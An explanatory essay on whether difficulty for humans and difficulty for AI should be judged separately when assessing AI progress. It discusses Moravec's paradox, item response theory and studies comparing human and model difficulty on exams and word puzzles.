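# Whether tasks hard for humans and tasks hard for AI should be separated when judging AI progress

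## The question and the terms it needs

How hard a task is for people and how hard it is for an artificial intelligence (AI) system are two separate quantities. Researchers, companies and journalists judge AI progress largely by which tasks AI systems complete or fail, and they usually judge the difficulty of those tasks from human experience. The design of benchmarks (standard sets of tasks for comparing systems) and arguments about how close AI has come to human abilities depend partly on whether human experience is a fair guide, and whether tasks that are hard for people should be counted separately from tasks that are hard for AI.

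Suppose a user asks an image generator, a program that makes pictures from written descriptions, for a raven with a key in its mouth and gets a raven with the key on the ground beside it. The program has failed the request, but it is less obvious what the failure is evidence of, because most people could not paint the scene either, at least not to the finish that users expect of such a program.

Failures of this kind persisted into early 2026. *SANEval* (2026), a benchmark for image generators, reports that these systems still struggle with "seemingly simple compositional tasks", such as giving each of several objects its own colour or placing objects correctly in relation to each other. Calling these tasks simple implicitly compares the systems with people. Nearly anyone can understand such a request, but far fewer people can paint the picture. To check the benchmark's automatic scores,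 four annotators rated 500 pairs of prompt and picture, a job that requires understanding the request but not painting it. Whether the request counts as easy for people therefore depends on whether the task is to judge a picture or to make one.

### Human difficulty and AI difficulty

Human difficulty is how likely a stated group of people is to fail a task, or how long they need for it, under stated conditions. A task can be easy on one measure and hard on the other, and both measures depend on the tools people have. In *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, written for the research organisation Epoch AI, Ege Erdil (2024) gives the example of multiplying two ten-digit numbers, and specifies that people find this hard "in their heads". Without paper, almost everyone fails. With paper, a careful adult will probably succeed but needs a good while. With a calculator, the same multiplication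 is hardly difficult at all.

The choice of group matters just as much. *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used 667 questions from the United States Medical Licensing Examination, each answered by more than 300 medical students. A question that half of those students miss is moderately hard for medical students, but adults who never studied medicine would be close to guessing blindly.

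In *AI-Complete, AI-Hard, or AI-Easy* (2012), the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy similarly distinguished the best human performance from the average. He imagined a "human oracle", a function that takes a question and returns what human minds would answer. One version, HumanBest, combines all human minds and can do whatever any single person can do. The other, HumanAverage, returns the average decision of all of them. Painting the raven is easy for HumanBest, since some painter can do it, but hard by the standard of the average adult. People who disagree about whether a task is "hard for humans" may have different oracles in mind.

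Yampolskiy also reports a more detailed version of the oracle, which Dafna Shahaf and Eyal Amir published in 2007. In their version, the human answers correctly only with a certain probability, or takes an amount of time that depends on the length of the question. They also added a term for reward, because people do better on tasks that pay. The probability and the time correspond to the two measures of human difficulty. The reward is an easily forgotten condition that a tester has to state.

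AI difficulty is likewise how likely a stated AI system is to fail a task at a stated date, with stated tools and instructions. Testers together call the tools, instructions and number of permitted attempts the elicitation method, meaning how they get a system to show what it can do. Difficulty can change with the system, the date or the elicitation method. On 1,385 mathematics questions from the SAT, the American college admission test, Li and colleagues found that Llama 2 7B, a small language model from 2023, answered 23.0% correctly, while GPT-5, from August 2025, answered 92.4%. It was reasonable to say that SAT mathematics is hard for language models based on Llama 2 7B's score, but it would be false based on GPT-5's.

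Changing a model's instructions does not always affect its accuracy much. When the same researchers told models to answer as a weak, average or strong student would, accuracy typically changed by less than 1%. But on a task like multiplication, a language model is much more likely to succeed with a calculator than without one. A model's failure rate reported without the elicitation method is therefore about as informative as a human failure rate reported without saying whether people had paper.

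Both definitions also need a rule for what counts as failure. Human difficulty is very high if the raven has to look like a professional illustrator's work, but low if a pencil sketch with the key visibly in the beak is enough. Someone who holds the program to one rule and people to the other is comparing two different tasks.

### Putting difficulty on a scale

Educational testing has a standard way of turning right and wrong answers into a measure of difficulty. Item response theory, the branch of statistics that deals with this, treats each answer as the outcome of a contest between the ability of the person and the difficulty of the question (the "item"). Its simplest form, the one-parameter or Rasch model, is the one that Li and colleagues used:

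P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(ability − difficulty)))

When ability equals difficulty, the exponent is zero and the chance of success is 50%. The chance is about 73% when ability exceeds difficulty by 1 and about 12% when it falls short by 2. Statisticians choose the ability and difficulty values that best reproduce the table of which test-takers answered which questions correctly.

Suppose a researcher gives the same task to a group of people and to a collection of AI models, and fits the formula to each group separately, with average ability set at 0 in both. Among the people the task comes out with a difficulty of 2, so a person of average ability has a 12% chance. Among the models it comes out at −1, so an average model has a 73% chance. The task has two difficulty values, and neither of them is the "real" one. (The numbers are invented for the example.)

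Putting people and models into a single pool does not remove the need for separate difficulty values when the two groups disagree about which tasks are harder. Under the one-parameter model, if task A has a lower difficulty than task B, every examinee, whatever their ability, has a better chance on A than on B. In Erdil's other example, people find it easy to draw a box around each cat in a photograph and hard to multiply ten-digit numbers in their heads. Computers could do the multiplication in the 1950s, but by his account they took until the 2010s to match people at finding the cats. The model would have to give the cat task the lower difficulty to fit people's results and the higher difficulty to fit those of a 1990s computer, so no single pair of values can fit both.

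Only the gap between ability and difficulty enters the formula, so adding 5 to every ability and every difficulty changes nothing, and the zero point is a convention. A difficulty of 2 among people means "hard relative to these people". Researchers can compare the order of tasks across the separate human and AI scales fairly safely, but to compare levels they need something that ties the scales together. This is a practical problem for people who want to try out exam questions on language models instead of students. *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration*, a 2026 paper, requires a useful simulation to keep the questions in the same order of difficulty and to match the human level of difficulty. As an example of trouble with the level, it cites work by Brant and colleagues on a Brazilian national exam of 1,031 questions, where ten language models systematically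 underestimated how hard the questions were.

Real exams show the gap between the two values. Li and colleagues treated 21 language models as a class of students and compared their results with those of human test-takers. Of the third of the medical exam questions that medical students found hardest, 70.4% were solved by more than 90% of the models. On the other three exams, one in English reading and two from the SAT, the corresponding share was between 22.1% and 32.2%. The opposite case was almost absent. Of the third of the questions that people found easiest, only 0% to 1.3% were too hard for most of the models.

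This result is limited in two ways. First, all four exams consist of written questions with definite answers and leave out walking, handling objects and all other tasks not done in writing, so the near absence of questions that are hard only for AI applies only to this sort of exam. Second, the models had become too good for the formula to make fine distinctions in difficulty. Over 90% of them solved 75.6% of all the medical questions, and when almost every examinee gets a question right, there are few wrong answers from which to estimate its difficulty.

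### Two meanings of "AI-hard"

Writers on AI use the expression "AI-hard" in two ways, and the confusion has consequences for what a failure means.

In one usage, a task is AI-hard if current programs cannot do it. Von Ahn, Blum and colleagues (2003), in *CAPTCHA*, used this idea to build a security tool, an automated test that people pass and current programs fail, such as reading distorted letters on a web page. Their definition, as Yampolskiy quotes it, counts something as an AI problem only if some fraction of humans can answer random instances of it correctly with more than a given probability, δ. The problem is hard if no current program reaches δ within a set time and AI researchers agree that such a program is difficult to find. Yampolskiy remarks that this makes hardness a matter of consensus among researchers, and that the definition requires only that some humans succeed, however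 long they take. A problem also stops being hard under this definition once a program meets that threshold in time. Website operators had to retire the original CAPTCHA once programs solved it better than people, according to *What is AGI-hard*, a 2022 post in the Latent Space newsletter.

In the other usage, "AI-hard" means much the same as "AI-complete", a term for tasks that people believe only a system with general human-level intelligence could solve. Fanya Montalvo coined "AI-complete" in the 1980s by analogy with "NP-complete", which in the theory of computation describes problems so closely linked that a fast method for any one of them would give a fast method for all. Erik Mueller used the term in his 1987 doctoral dissertation, where he called daydreaming another AI-complete problem and explained that solving any one would solve all the others. The *Jargon File*, a glossary of programmers'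 slang, had an entry for the term by 1991. It described such problems as "just too hard" and gave two examples, building a system that sees as well as a human and one that understands and speaks a language as well as a human.

Yampolskiy tried to define the slang term mathematically. In his definition, a problem is AI-complete if the human oracle can solve it and every other problem the oracle can solve can be efficiently converted into it. A problem is AI-hard if it is at least as difficult as some AI-complete problem, whether or not any human can solve it. His first AI-complete problem is the Turing test, in which a machine has to pass for a person in written conversation. He argues that the judge may ask anything, so any problem humans can solve can become one of the judge's questions. Chess is not AI-complete, because a starting position on the board can encode too little information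 to represent all those problems. Programming is AI-hard but not AI-complete, because it includes assignments that no human is known to be able to carry out.

The proof works because the human oracle has every human ability by construction, but it doesn't show how difficult the Turing test is for any actual machine. The informal label rests on a belief that can turn out to be wrong. In 2012, Yampolskiy listed machine translation as a probable AI-complete problem. Language models now translate routinely, yet few people take that as proof that they have general human-level intelligence.

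The Latent Space post revived the older sense under the name "AGI-hard", after artificial general intelligence (AGI), and recommended the label as a way to end fruitless debates about future products. It advised builders to treat any product that requires solving an AGI-hard problem as science fiction until AGI exists. The label therefore predicts that no future system short of AGI will solve the problem. Calling a task hard for AI is a more modest claim, which a test can settle, that the best systems at a given date usually fail it.

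### Four kinds of task

The roboticist Hans Moravec is usually credited with observing that tasks hard for humans can be easy for machines, and vice versa. In his book *Mind Children* (1988), he wrote that it was comparatively easy to make computers perform like adults on intelligence tests or at checkers, and "difficult or impossible to give them the skills of a one-year-old" in perception and movement. In *The Universal Robot* (1991), he recalled that in the early 1970s, programs for pure reasoning had done about as well as college freshmen, while even the best programs for steering a robot arm needed hours to find and lift a few blocks on a tabletop, and often failed. Other researchers of the 1980s, including Marvin Minsky and Rodney Brooks, made similar remarks, and the pattern became known as Moravec's paradox.

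Moravec's contrast covers only two kinds of task, those hard only for people and those hard only for AI. Arvind Narayanan (2026), in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, adds the other two. Many tasks are easy for both, like playing tic-tac-toe, and nobody remarks on them. Many others are hard for both, like reading undeciphered ancient scripts, and these get little attention because there is almost no progress to report. The table gives one example of each kind, with the date of the evidence.

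| Kind of task | Example | Basis for the classification |
|---|---|---|
| Easy for both | Playing tic-tac-toe | Narayanan, January 2026: programmers solve thousands of such tasks without fuss |
| Hard only for people | Answering the medical licensing questions that medical students find hardest | Li and colleagues, December 2025: more than 90% of 21 models solve 70.4% of them |
| Hard only for AI | Playing a casual game of soccer, with a robot body | Narayanan, January 2026: easy for humans, currently hard for AI |
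| Hard for both | Predicting stock prices | Narayanan, January 2026: essentially no progress |

The soccer entry is the most likely to change. Narayanan warns against taking comfort in how poorly robots perform now. He notes that recognising objects in photographs was also a standard example of a task that is hard only for AI, until AI performance improved sharply around 2012.

His main objection to the paradox is that a negative relation between human and AI difficulty is bound to appear if researchers look only at the two kinds of task that interest them. Suppose that, of 1,000 tasks, 400 are easy for both people and AI, 400 are hard for both, 100 are hard only for people and 100 are hard only for AI. Across all 1,000, human and AI difficulty are fairly well correlated, at 0.6 on a scale from −1 to 1. If we remove the 800 tasks that are easy for both or hard for both, the correlation among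 the remaining 200 is exactly −1.

The argument does not establish the true correlation between human and AI difficulty. Narayanan notes that nobody has tested the paradox on a proper sample of tasks, and his own alternative has not been measured on one either. Erdil judges that human difficulty "at best weakly correlates" with AI difficulty, though he also rejects the view that the two are unrelated. Any measured correlation will depend on which tasks are included, and there is no agreed list of all tasks from which to draw a sample.

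The four kinds are still a useful check when judging a single failure. When an AI system fails a task, the failure alone doesn't show whether people do the task with ease or nearly everybody fails it. The Latent Space post applies this check in one place and omits it in another. It rejects a saying often attributed to F. Scott Fitzgerald, that a first-rate intelligence can hold two opposing ideas in mind and still function, as a test for AI because many humans would fail it. Later, to illustrate what the language models of 2022 lacked, the post asks whether AI could invent calculus from first principles or derive the theory of relativity from thought experiments, though only a handful of people have ever done either. These may be fair questions to ask about AGI if HumanBest is the standard, but the post doesn't state that standard alongside them. The tendency at issue, in image generation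 as much as in physics, is to count a failure against the AI without asking whether people would fail too.

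## Why a task can be hard for people and easy for machines, or the reverse

People find a task hard when it strains a limit of the human mind or body, and AI systems have limits of their own. The two sets partly overlap, sometimes for different reasons, so it is more useful to examine each cause of difficulty separately than to ask whether machines are good at "hard things" in general.

### What makes tasks hard for people

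One cause is that people have a small working memory, which holds information while they use it. *The Relation Between Memory Speed and Capacity* recounts that the psychologist Miller estimated its limit at about seven items, such as unrelated digits, and that Cowan later put it at about four meaningful groups. A person multiplying ten-digit numbers mentally exceeds this limit almost at once.

Gong (2026), in *Language Models Share a Readout Bottleneck in Working Memory*, gave 15 language models the N-back task, in which the examinee sees a stream of letters and reports for each one whether it matches the letter N places earlier. The models got worse as N grew, as people do, even though a language model can look back at any part of its input at every step. Their median sensitivity, a score on which guessing earns 0, fell from 2.57 when N was 1 to 0.52 when N was 6. When N was 2, they wrongly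 reported a match for 79% of the letters that had instead appeared one or three places earlier, compared with 4% of other non-matches.

The models kept every letter, but competing letters interfered with the answer, which is also a leading explanation of human errors on this task. On most of the matches that the models missed, the components doing the task were directed at the right letter. A simple classifier could also usually detect from a model's internal activity that a repeated letter was in the wrong place, even when the model accepted it as a match. When Gong partly erased the identities of the competing letters, sensitivity rose in 42 of 43 comparisons. The result may not carry over to larger models that can write out their working, because the largest model tested had only 14 billion parameters and all the models had to answer immediately, without notes.

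People are also slow at anything they have to do one step at a time. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) describes a survey by Zheng and Meister that puts the rate at around 10 bits per second across typing, movement, perception and memory, where one bit settles a choice between two equally likely options. The rate counts only differences that change the outcome, so it includes a typist's choice of key but not the force of the keystroke. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) notes that the exact figure is contested, though its own estimate for the serial stage of human thought is still only tens of bits per second. This limit largely doesn't apply to machines. Erdil points out that many language models can read 50,000 words in 10 seconds and then answer complex questions about them fairly accurately. A person reading 250 words a minute would need more than three hours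 just to read them.

Rare knowledge makes a question hard for most people because few of them have studied the subject. Language models train on far more text than anyone can read, so medical licensing questions are much easier for them than for medical students. But a question that requires rare knowledge is not necessarily demanding. *We're Finding Out What Humans are Bad At*, an essay on AI progress, observes that most adults outside Canada probably cannot name the leader of a single Canadian province, but nobody would call someone superhuman for naming all ten. AI loses its advantage when the knowledge is unwritten or nobody has it. Narayanan argues in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* that the available medical knowledge limits medical reasoning by AI just as it limits doctors.

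A task that requires trained motor skill from people can be easy for a machine that doesn't have to move anything. Painters need years to learn to control a brush, but an image generator outputs pixels and needs no brush. A robot doing a plumber's work has to perform the plumber's trained movements, as well as the grasping and balancing that the plumber mastered as a small child. Narayanan gives the example of a chess robot, for which moving the pieces is harder than choosing the moves.

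Finally, long tasks are tedious, and people make slips. Suppose that each step of a task succeeds 99% of the time, that slips are independent and that nobody checks the work. The chance of completing 100 steps without an error is then 0.99^100, or about 37%, and for 500 steps it is below 1%. The arithmetic is the same for a person and a language model. An ordinary computer program avoids this build-up of errors because its error rate per step is practically zero. Language models do not get bored, as far as anyone knows, but they do miss instructions. *Instruction Capacity* (2026) cites earlier work in which the best of 20 models followed only 68% of its instructions when given 500.

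### Long multiplication and the calculator

Multiplying large numbers is the clearest example of a task that is hard for people and easy for machines. To multiply an n-digit number by an m-digit number on paper, a person multiplies every digit of one by every digit of the other and adds up the results. This takes n × m small multiplications, so two five-digit numbers take 25, two ten-digit numbers take 100, and two 1,000-digit numbers take a million. *We're Finding Out What Humans are Bad At* estimates that a person would need weeks to multiply two 1,000-digit numbers and would almost certainly make mistakes, while the processor of a cheap smartphone does more such multiplications in one second than a person could in a lifetime.

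A pocket calculator multiplies correctly until the product has too many digits to fit, which engineers call overflow. The length of the product depends on n + m, the total number of digits in the two numbers being multiplied, not on n × m. A simple calculator with room for ten digits can multiply any two five-digit numbers, because the largest possible product, 9,999,800,001, just fits. It cannot give the exact product of a ten-digit and a two-digit number, because even the smallest has 11 digits. Yet the problem the calculator fails at is slightly easier for a person working on paper, since it takes 20 small multiplications instead of 25.

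It is risky to judge a machine's ability by how much human effort it saves. *METR Time Horizon 2.0*, a tongue-in-cheek post, rated Microsoft Excel with a method that the evaluation organisation METR uses for AI systems. The method rates a system by how long people need for the tasks it completes. On the post's 23 tasks, Excel had a 50% chance of completing work that takes an unaided person 54 working weeks.

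Language models run on the same kind of hardware as calculators but do not multiply like them. In *Close enough?*, Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026) gave several small models 16,991 multiplication problems and found frequent errors. In small Qwen models, most wrong digits near the right-hand end of the answer still matched the correct digit in being odd or even, a pattern that calculators do not produce.

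### What makes tasks hard for AI

The multiplication errors come partly from the limited computation a model can do before it answers. Most language models are transformers, which produce text one piece at a time and pass each piece through the same number of layers, however hard the question is. The model can do more work only by writing out intermediate steps and reading them back, much as a person uses paper.

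*Algorithmic Scratchpads and Curriculum Staging for Arithmetic Reasoning in Tiny Transformers* (2026) traced a failure of this sort step by step. A six-layer model scored 0% on multi-digit multiplication, although it got the single-digit products right and attached the right number of zeros. It failed when the prescribed format required it to add as many as nine numbers in a single step, even though it could add two numbers almost perfectly. *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (2025) found that models learned multiplication quickly when every training example contained the full schoolbook working. When only 10% or 25% of the examples contained it, accuracy began near zero and reached 100% after further training that rewarded correct answers.

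Some of the difficulty comes from how the network learns, though, rather than from limited capacity to compute. According to *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* (2025), standard training fails to teach the links between distant digits that the middle digits of a product depend on. After a change to the training that favoured those links, the network reached perfect accuracy without writing out any steps.

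Some tasks are easy for people but hard for language models because models receive text as tokens, chunks that are often several letters or digits long. Each token reaches the network as a single unit, so the input does not directly show how many times a letter occurs in a word. A person can see the letters and count them, but a model must have learned the spelling of its tokens from other text or spell the word out first. Failure at this task is therefore weak evidence about the model's ability to count.

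A more general obstacle is a lack of suitable training data. Schaal (2025), in *A theory-based AI automation exposure index*, lists this among the factors that make work hard to automate, along with tacit knowledge, which people gain through experience and cannot easily put into words. Feedback also matters. Narayanan notes that a chess program can play millions of games and learn at once who won, but no one can give a model quick and accurate verdicts on millions of legal arguments. Law students manage with a few years of cases and corrections because people learn more from each example.

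Missing data may thus hurt AI so much because AI learns poorly from few examples. Erdil roughly estimates that the brain performs the equivalent of 10^14 to 10^16 arithmetic operations per second, or 10^23 to 10^25 by the age of 30. Leading AI systems already use at least as much computation and far more data. He argues that if they learned as efficiently as the brain, they would be superhuman at every task, so the brain must have better learning methods for at least some tasks.

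Vision remains a weakness even in models that are strong elsewhere. *An Exam for Active Observers* (July 2026) tested six leading models on 17 visual tasks, such as counting the separate regions in a picture. The best model, GPT-5.5, solved 10.6% of the 85 items, and Claude Fable 5, a strong coding model, solved 3.5%. Three people averaged 96.1%. That is a small human sample, and the test was built around tasks that require looking at a picture repeatedly, so the scores do not describe vision in general. Results from *LEVANTE-bench* (2026), which compares models with children on cognitive tasks, hint at a similar weakness. Models did very well on vocabulary but very badly at mentally rotating shapes.

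### The evolutionary explanation

Moravec thought many of these differences had a common cause. In *Mind Children* he wrote that the sensory and motor parts of the brain hold "a billion years of experience about the nature of the world". Natural selection has refined seeing and moving so well that people are hardly aware of doing them. Abstract thought is perhaps less than 100,000 years old. It feels difficult because it is slow and takes conscious effort, but Moravec believed it was not especially difficult in itself. An engineer who copies human vision therefore has to match a much more refined design than one who copies human arithmetic.

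In December 2024, Erdil accepted part of this explanation but objected that a skill's age alone cannot make it hard for machines. Basic communication is also old, yet computers pass information to each other far faster than people do. He therefore proposed two conditions for a skill to be hard for machines to match: it must be old, and being better at it must have greatly helped animals survive and reproduce. Vision and movement meet both conditions. Communication, he argued, fails the second, because an animal that communicates well gains little if the rest of its species communicates badly.

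The reply is plausible, but nobody has measured the past pressure on each skill, and it is easy to come up with a history that fits once we know how machines perform. The comparison also counts only the speed of transmission, but communication includes working out what a person meant by a vague remark, and computers had no early success at that.

Erdil estimates that the connections in a brain hold around 100 terabytes of information. The human genome holds well under one gigabyte, so it cannot store what an adult brain has learned. It can specify the brain's layout, some instincts and the way the brain learns. Evolution could have refined these, and Erdil expects old skills to get their advantage from them.

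He also explains why the pattern surprises people. They tend to judge a skill by how far the best are ahead of the average, and long selection leaves little variation. Most people control their muscles about equally well, but one mathematician may be ten times as productive as another. He therefore predicts that the larger the gap between the median person and the best, given equal training, the earlier AI should take over the task. On his list, mathematics, software engineering and digital art come before the work of mechanics, plumbers and surgeons. The gap is only a proxy, as he acknowledges, and it can mislead. For example, almost nobody can repeat a 1,000-digit number after one reading, so the gap between median and best is tiny, but any computer can do it.

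Schaal applied this account to over 19,000 work tasks from O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations. Three AI models rated each task on data, tacit knowledge, variation in human performance and the brain's advantage in learning. Management, science and engineering scored as most exposed to automation, and maintenance, agriculture and construction as least exposed. These results agree with Erdil's predictions but can hardly confirm them, because the ratings were based on his theory and no AI system attempted the tasks.

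Narayanan finds the evolutionary argument "highly dubious". The reasoning programs that impressed Moravec worked only where programmers could state all the rules. STRIPS, for example, planned how to stack blocks. Reasoning about law or scientific research also needs common sense, which believers in Moravec's paradox list as hard for AI. Narayanan suspects that a machine cannot acquire abstract reasoning without the older abilities it depends on. He thinks a task's difficulty for AI depends on whether its domain is closed, like chess, or open, like law.

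*Investigating Human–AI Discrepancies via Multiple-Solution Problems* (Wang, Insulla and Montanari, 2026) mentions recent AI solutions to long-standing open problems in mathematics. Mathematics is a recent skill, as Erdil's account requires, but it also has strict rules and proofs that others can check, so these solutions do not settle the matter. Legal argument would be a better test because it is just as recent but has no quick and reliable check.

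### Whether the pattern comes from the choice of examples

The evolutionary explanation assumes a pattern that Narayanan doubts is real. His selection objection is that people overlook tasks that are easy for both humans and AI, or hard for both. Tasks that are easy for people but hard for AI attract attention because they make good research goals, since people show that they can be done. Tasks that are hard for people but easy for machines, such as searching the web, attract attention because they are worth a lot of money.

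The online post *Moravec's Paradox Comes From The Availability Heuristic* makes the same argument from psychology. The availability heuristic is judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind, and results that match expectations are easy to forget. Single-digit arithmetic is easy for both people and computers, and geopolitical forecasting is hard for both, but neither is memorable. The post concludes that there is probably little or no correlation between difficulty for people and difficulty for machines. The argument doesn't establish this, because the correlation could be positive once the forgotten tasks are counted, as in the earlier example of 1,000 tasks.

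A reader's reply to the post suggests why both impressions might be partly right. Human ability may cover only a narrow band of each kind of difficulty. On an imagined scale from 0 to 10, people might find object recognition easy at 8 and hard at 9, but symbol manipulation easy at 0.5 and very hard at 1.5. A machine that reached 5 on both scales would fail every recognition task people find easy and succeed at every symbol task they find hard. People and machines could still agree perfectly about which tasks are harder within each scale. Wang and colleagues found a similar pattern in five families of puzzles. Human and model difficulty agreed within each family, but when all the puzzles were pooled, those that were harder for people tended to be easier for models.

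Another reader, commenting on Narayanan's essay at AI as Normal Technology, replied that the paradox was never meant to cover all tasks, only to describe the irony that chess is trivial for a computer while filling a dishwasher is not. A few clear examples are enough to establish that modest claim, so the selection objection does not refute it. The objection does undermine any forecast that a task will be easy for AI because people find it hard.

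Narayanan would test the stronger claim by plotting how hard each task in a sample is for people against how hard it is for AI. The sample would have to come from a list of tasks compiled without AI in mind, including dull and hopeless ones. Testers would also have to decide how finely to divide the tasks, since "run a restaurant" could count as one task or several hundred, and that choice would change the correlation. O*NET is the closest existing list, but it covers only what people do for pay. It omits recognising a friend's face, which almost everyone can do, and it probably includes few tasks at which everyone fails, because employers seldom pay for those.

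## How closely human and AI difficulty agree when measured

Narayanan's proposed plot would need a sample of all tasks, but researchers have compared people and AI on the same questions in narrower fields, such as medicine and word puzzles. Most report a rank correlation, which measures how closely the order of questions from easiest to hardest for people matches the order for AI, regardless of how hard the questions are in absolute terms. The correlation is 1 when the two orders match, −1 when one reverses the other, and about 0 when they are unrelated.

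### Five families of tasks in 2024

In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024) tested 32 language models from 2020 to 2023, up to GPT-4. The questions came from five families: adding numbers of up to 100 digits, unscrambling anagrams, naming the largest city within a given distance of another, answering science questions from basic to graduate level, and transforming information, such as putting a patient's drugs in alphabetical order. The researchers asked each question in 15 wordings and collected about 4.2 million answers.

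They placed every question on a scale of human difficulty from 0 to 100, where 100 means that everyone would fail. They calculated the difficulty of sums from the number of carries and the difficulty of anagrams from the number of letters. Unscrambling "efe" scored 18, and unscrambling the 16 letters of "acknowledgements" scored 97. However, they fitted the scale to the failure rates that a group of mostly non-experts expected rather than to actual failure rates, so it shows how hard the questions look to that group.

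Models succeeded less often as difficulty rose on this scale, and the correlation was high except for the BLOOM family of models on addition. Yet models made errors at almost every level of difficulty. No model in Meta's LLaMA family reached 60% correct even on the easiest questions. GPT-4 improved on its predecessor mainly on medium and hard questions, and it was nearly perfect only on the easier science questions. Zhou and colleagues describe a user who knows that a model can add 50-digit numbers and is baffled when it fails at 3913 + 92.

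A model's order of difficulty can correlate highly with the human order even when the model makes errors at every level. If its success rate falls steadily from 70% on the easiest questions to 10% on the hardest, the two orders agree perfectly, but the model still gets three in ten of the easiest questions wrong. Zhou and colleagues also measured how close each model came to answering every question correctly below some level of difficulty and none above it. Models with additional training to follow instructions gave more correct answers than the versions without it but did worse on this measure.

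Some of these results have changed with newer models. Zhou and colleagues left out models that use tools or elaborate reasoning techniques, noting that these might behave differently. On some recent tests, the best models answer nearly every question correctly, so their success rate hardly falls as questions get harder for people. Errors on questions that people find easy are now much rarer, but they still occur.

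### German medical examinations

*Evaluating foundation models on official German medical licensing examinations* (Cirkel, Knitza and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on the questions that medical students had faced between 2019 and 2024. The examination authority supplied the share of students who answered each question correctly, so human difficulty is based on how these students actually performed. Students take one exam after their second year, mostly on basic science, and another after their fifth, mostly on clinical knowledge. The rank correlation between student difficulty and model difficulty was 0.318 across 3,227 text questions from the second-year exam and 0.333 across 3,244 from the fifth-year exam.

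For the strongest models, a question's difficulty for students made little difference. GPT-5.4 scored 99.2% on the 128 second-year text questions that at most 30% of students had answered correctly, compared with 99.5% on all the text questions. On the fifth-year exam, its score fell from 98.0% overall to 95.9% on the 197 questions that were hardest for students, so its error rate roughly doubled but stayed low. GPT-3.5 Turbo, a version of which Zhou and colleagues had tested, scored only 66.2% on a recent set of text questions from these exams.

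Cirkel and colleagues also counted how many questions were hard for students, for models, or for both. They called a question hard for models if at least two of ten strong models got it wrong. The counts for the second-year exam illustrate what a correlation of about 0.3 means.

| Students' results | Two or more of ten strong models failed | One or none failed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| At most 30% correct | 12 | 116 | 128 |
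| More than 30% correct | 81 | 3,018 | 3,099 |

Of the 128 questions that were very hard for students, 12 (9.4%) were also hard for the models, compared with 81 of the other 3,099 (2.6%). A question was therefore more than three times as likely to be hard for the models if it was very hard for students. But using the students' hardest questions to predict the models' would give 116 false alarms and miss 81 of the 93 questions that were hard for the models. Students averaged 55.8% on those 93 questions, compared with 71.2% on all the text questions, so they were harder than usual for students but far from the hardest.

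If human and AI difficulty follow a joint bell curve with a rank correlation of 0.3, then for two questions picked at random, the one that is harder for people is also harder for AI about 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. This rises to about 67% at a correlation of 0.5, and even at 0.9 the order is reversed for about one pair in seven. At a correlation of 0.3, human difficulty can help someone choose 500 questions that will be somewhat harder for AI on average, but it is a poor guide to whether an AI system will fail a particular one.

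### Word puzzles

In *Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models*, Tuck and Verma (2025) compared human and AI difficulty on 58 daily puzzles from the *New York Times* Spelling Bee, in which players form as many words as they can from seven letters, one of them compulsory. For every word, they had the success rate of 10,000 players, a much larger human sample than in most experiments. They compared these rates with the results of 39 combinations of model and settings and found rank correlations between 0.28 and 0.42, depending on the model. Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5-mini, the strongest models in the study, were at the top of this range.

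Players and models differed widely on some words. About 91% of players found "data", but the models missed it 94% of the time. For "papa", the figures were 89% and 96%. Tuck and Verma suggest that models rely too much on how common letter patterns are and so fail to produce words with unusual spellings, but they have not tested this hypothesis.

Small and medium-sized Qwen3 models made up 30 of the 39 combinations, and the best of these found only 23% of the valid words, so a high miss rate was normal for almost any word. The players could consult hints about the starting letters and lengths of the remaining words. Still, one would expect the few words a weak model finds to include very common ones.

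In *The Shared Word*, Van Noord and Voors (2026) created 200 test puzzles in Dutch that each give three clues to a single word. One puzzle describes a football coach, an alcoholic drink and a profession. The answer is *advocaat*, which is the coach's surname, a drink similar to eggnog, and the Dutch word for "lawyer". Three native speakers attempted each puzzle. The researchers then grouped the puzzles by how many speakers had solved them and calculated each model's accuracy in every group.

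| Model | No person solved it (43 puzzles) | One did (47) | Two did (53) | All three did (57) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 21.3% | 33.3% | 41.5% | 55.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 31.4% | 50.0% | 68.6% | 78.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, maximum reasoning | 72.5% | 90.4% | 93.4% | 95.3% |

All three models do better on the puzzles that more people solved, so human and AI difficulty clearly agree to some extent. GPT-5.6 Sol fails 27.5% of the puzzles that all three people missed and 4.7% of those that all three solved, so it is almost six times as likely to fail on the first group. Even so, the model will probably solve any given puzzle that all three people missed. The newest models also still make some errors on questions that people find easy, at least on this test.

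Three attempts per puzzle is a small sample. If half of all Dutch speakers can solve a puzzle, three random speakers will all miss it one time in eight, so some of the 43 puzzles are probably only moderately hard for people. The models may also have an advantage in knowledge, because van Noord and Voors took their clues from Dutch Wikipedia, which the models may have been trained on. A simple keyword search over the Wikipedia descriptions of 2,087 candidate answers ranked the right word first for 69% of the puzzles. Training on Wikipedia cannot be enough by itself, though, since no model with freely downloadable weights reached 40% overall.

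### Comparing whole tasks, and comparing raters

Other researchers compare average scores on whole tasks instead of single questions. *HUME* (El Assadi, Chung and colleagues, 2025) compared people with nine language models on tasks from a benchmark for text embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. The tasks included labelling the sentiment of a message, ranking documents by relevance, and rating how similar two sentences are. Across 19 pairs of task and language, the rank correlation between human and model scores was 0.52.

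That is the highest of these recent correlations, but also one of the least certain. With only 19 pairs, the 95% interval is roughly 0.1 to 0.8 by a standard approximation. Each task had at most 50 items and was done by one or two people, all of them study authors with experience in language technology. The tasks also use different scoring formulas. A formula that tends to give high numbers will place its tasks near the top for both people and models, which can make the two rankings agree more than they would if they reflected difficulty alone.

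Hardy (2026), in *Autoscoring Anticlimax*, found no reliable link between how hard exam questions are for people to grade and how hard they are for language models to grade. He combined 890 results from earlier studies in which models graded short answers written by schoolchildren. For each question, he compared how well the models' grades matched those of human raters with how well the raters' grades matched each other. After he accounted for other differences between the studies, the estimated effect of agreement among raters on the models' agreement with them was 0.00, with a 95% interval from −0.27 to 0.28. Some of the questions that people graded most consistently were the hardest for the models to grade.

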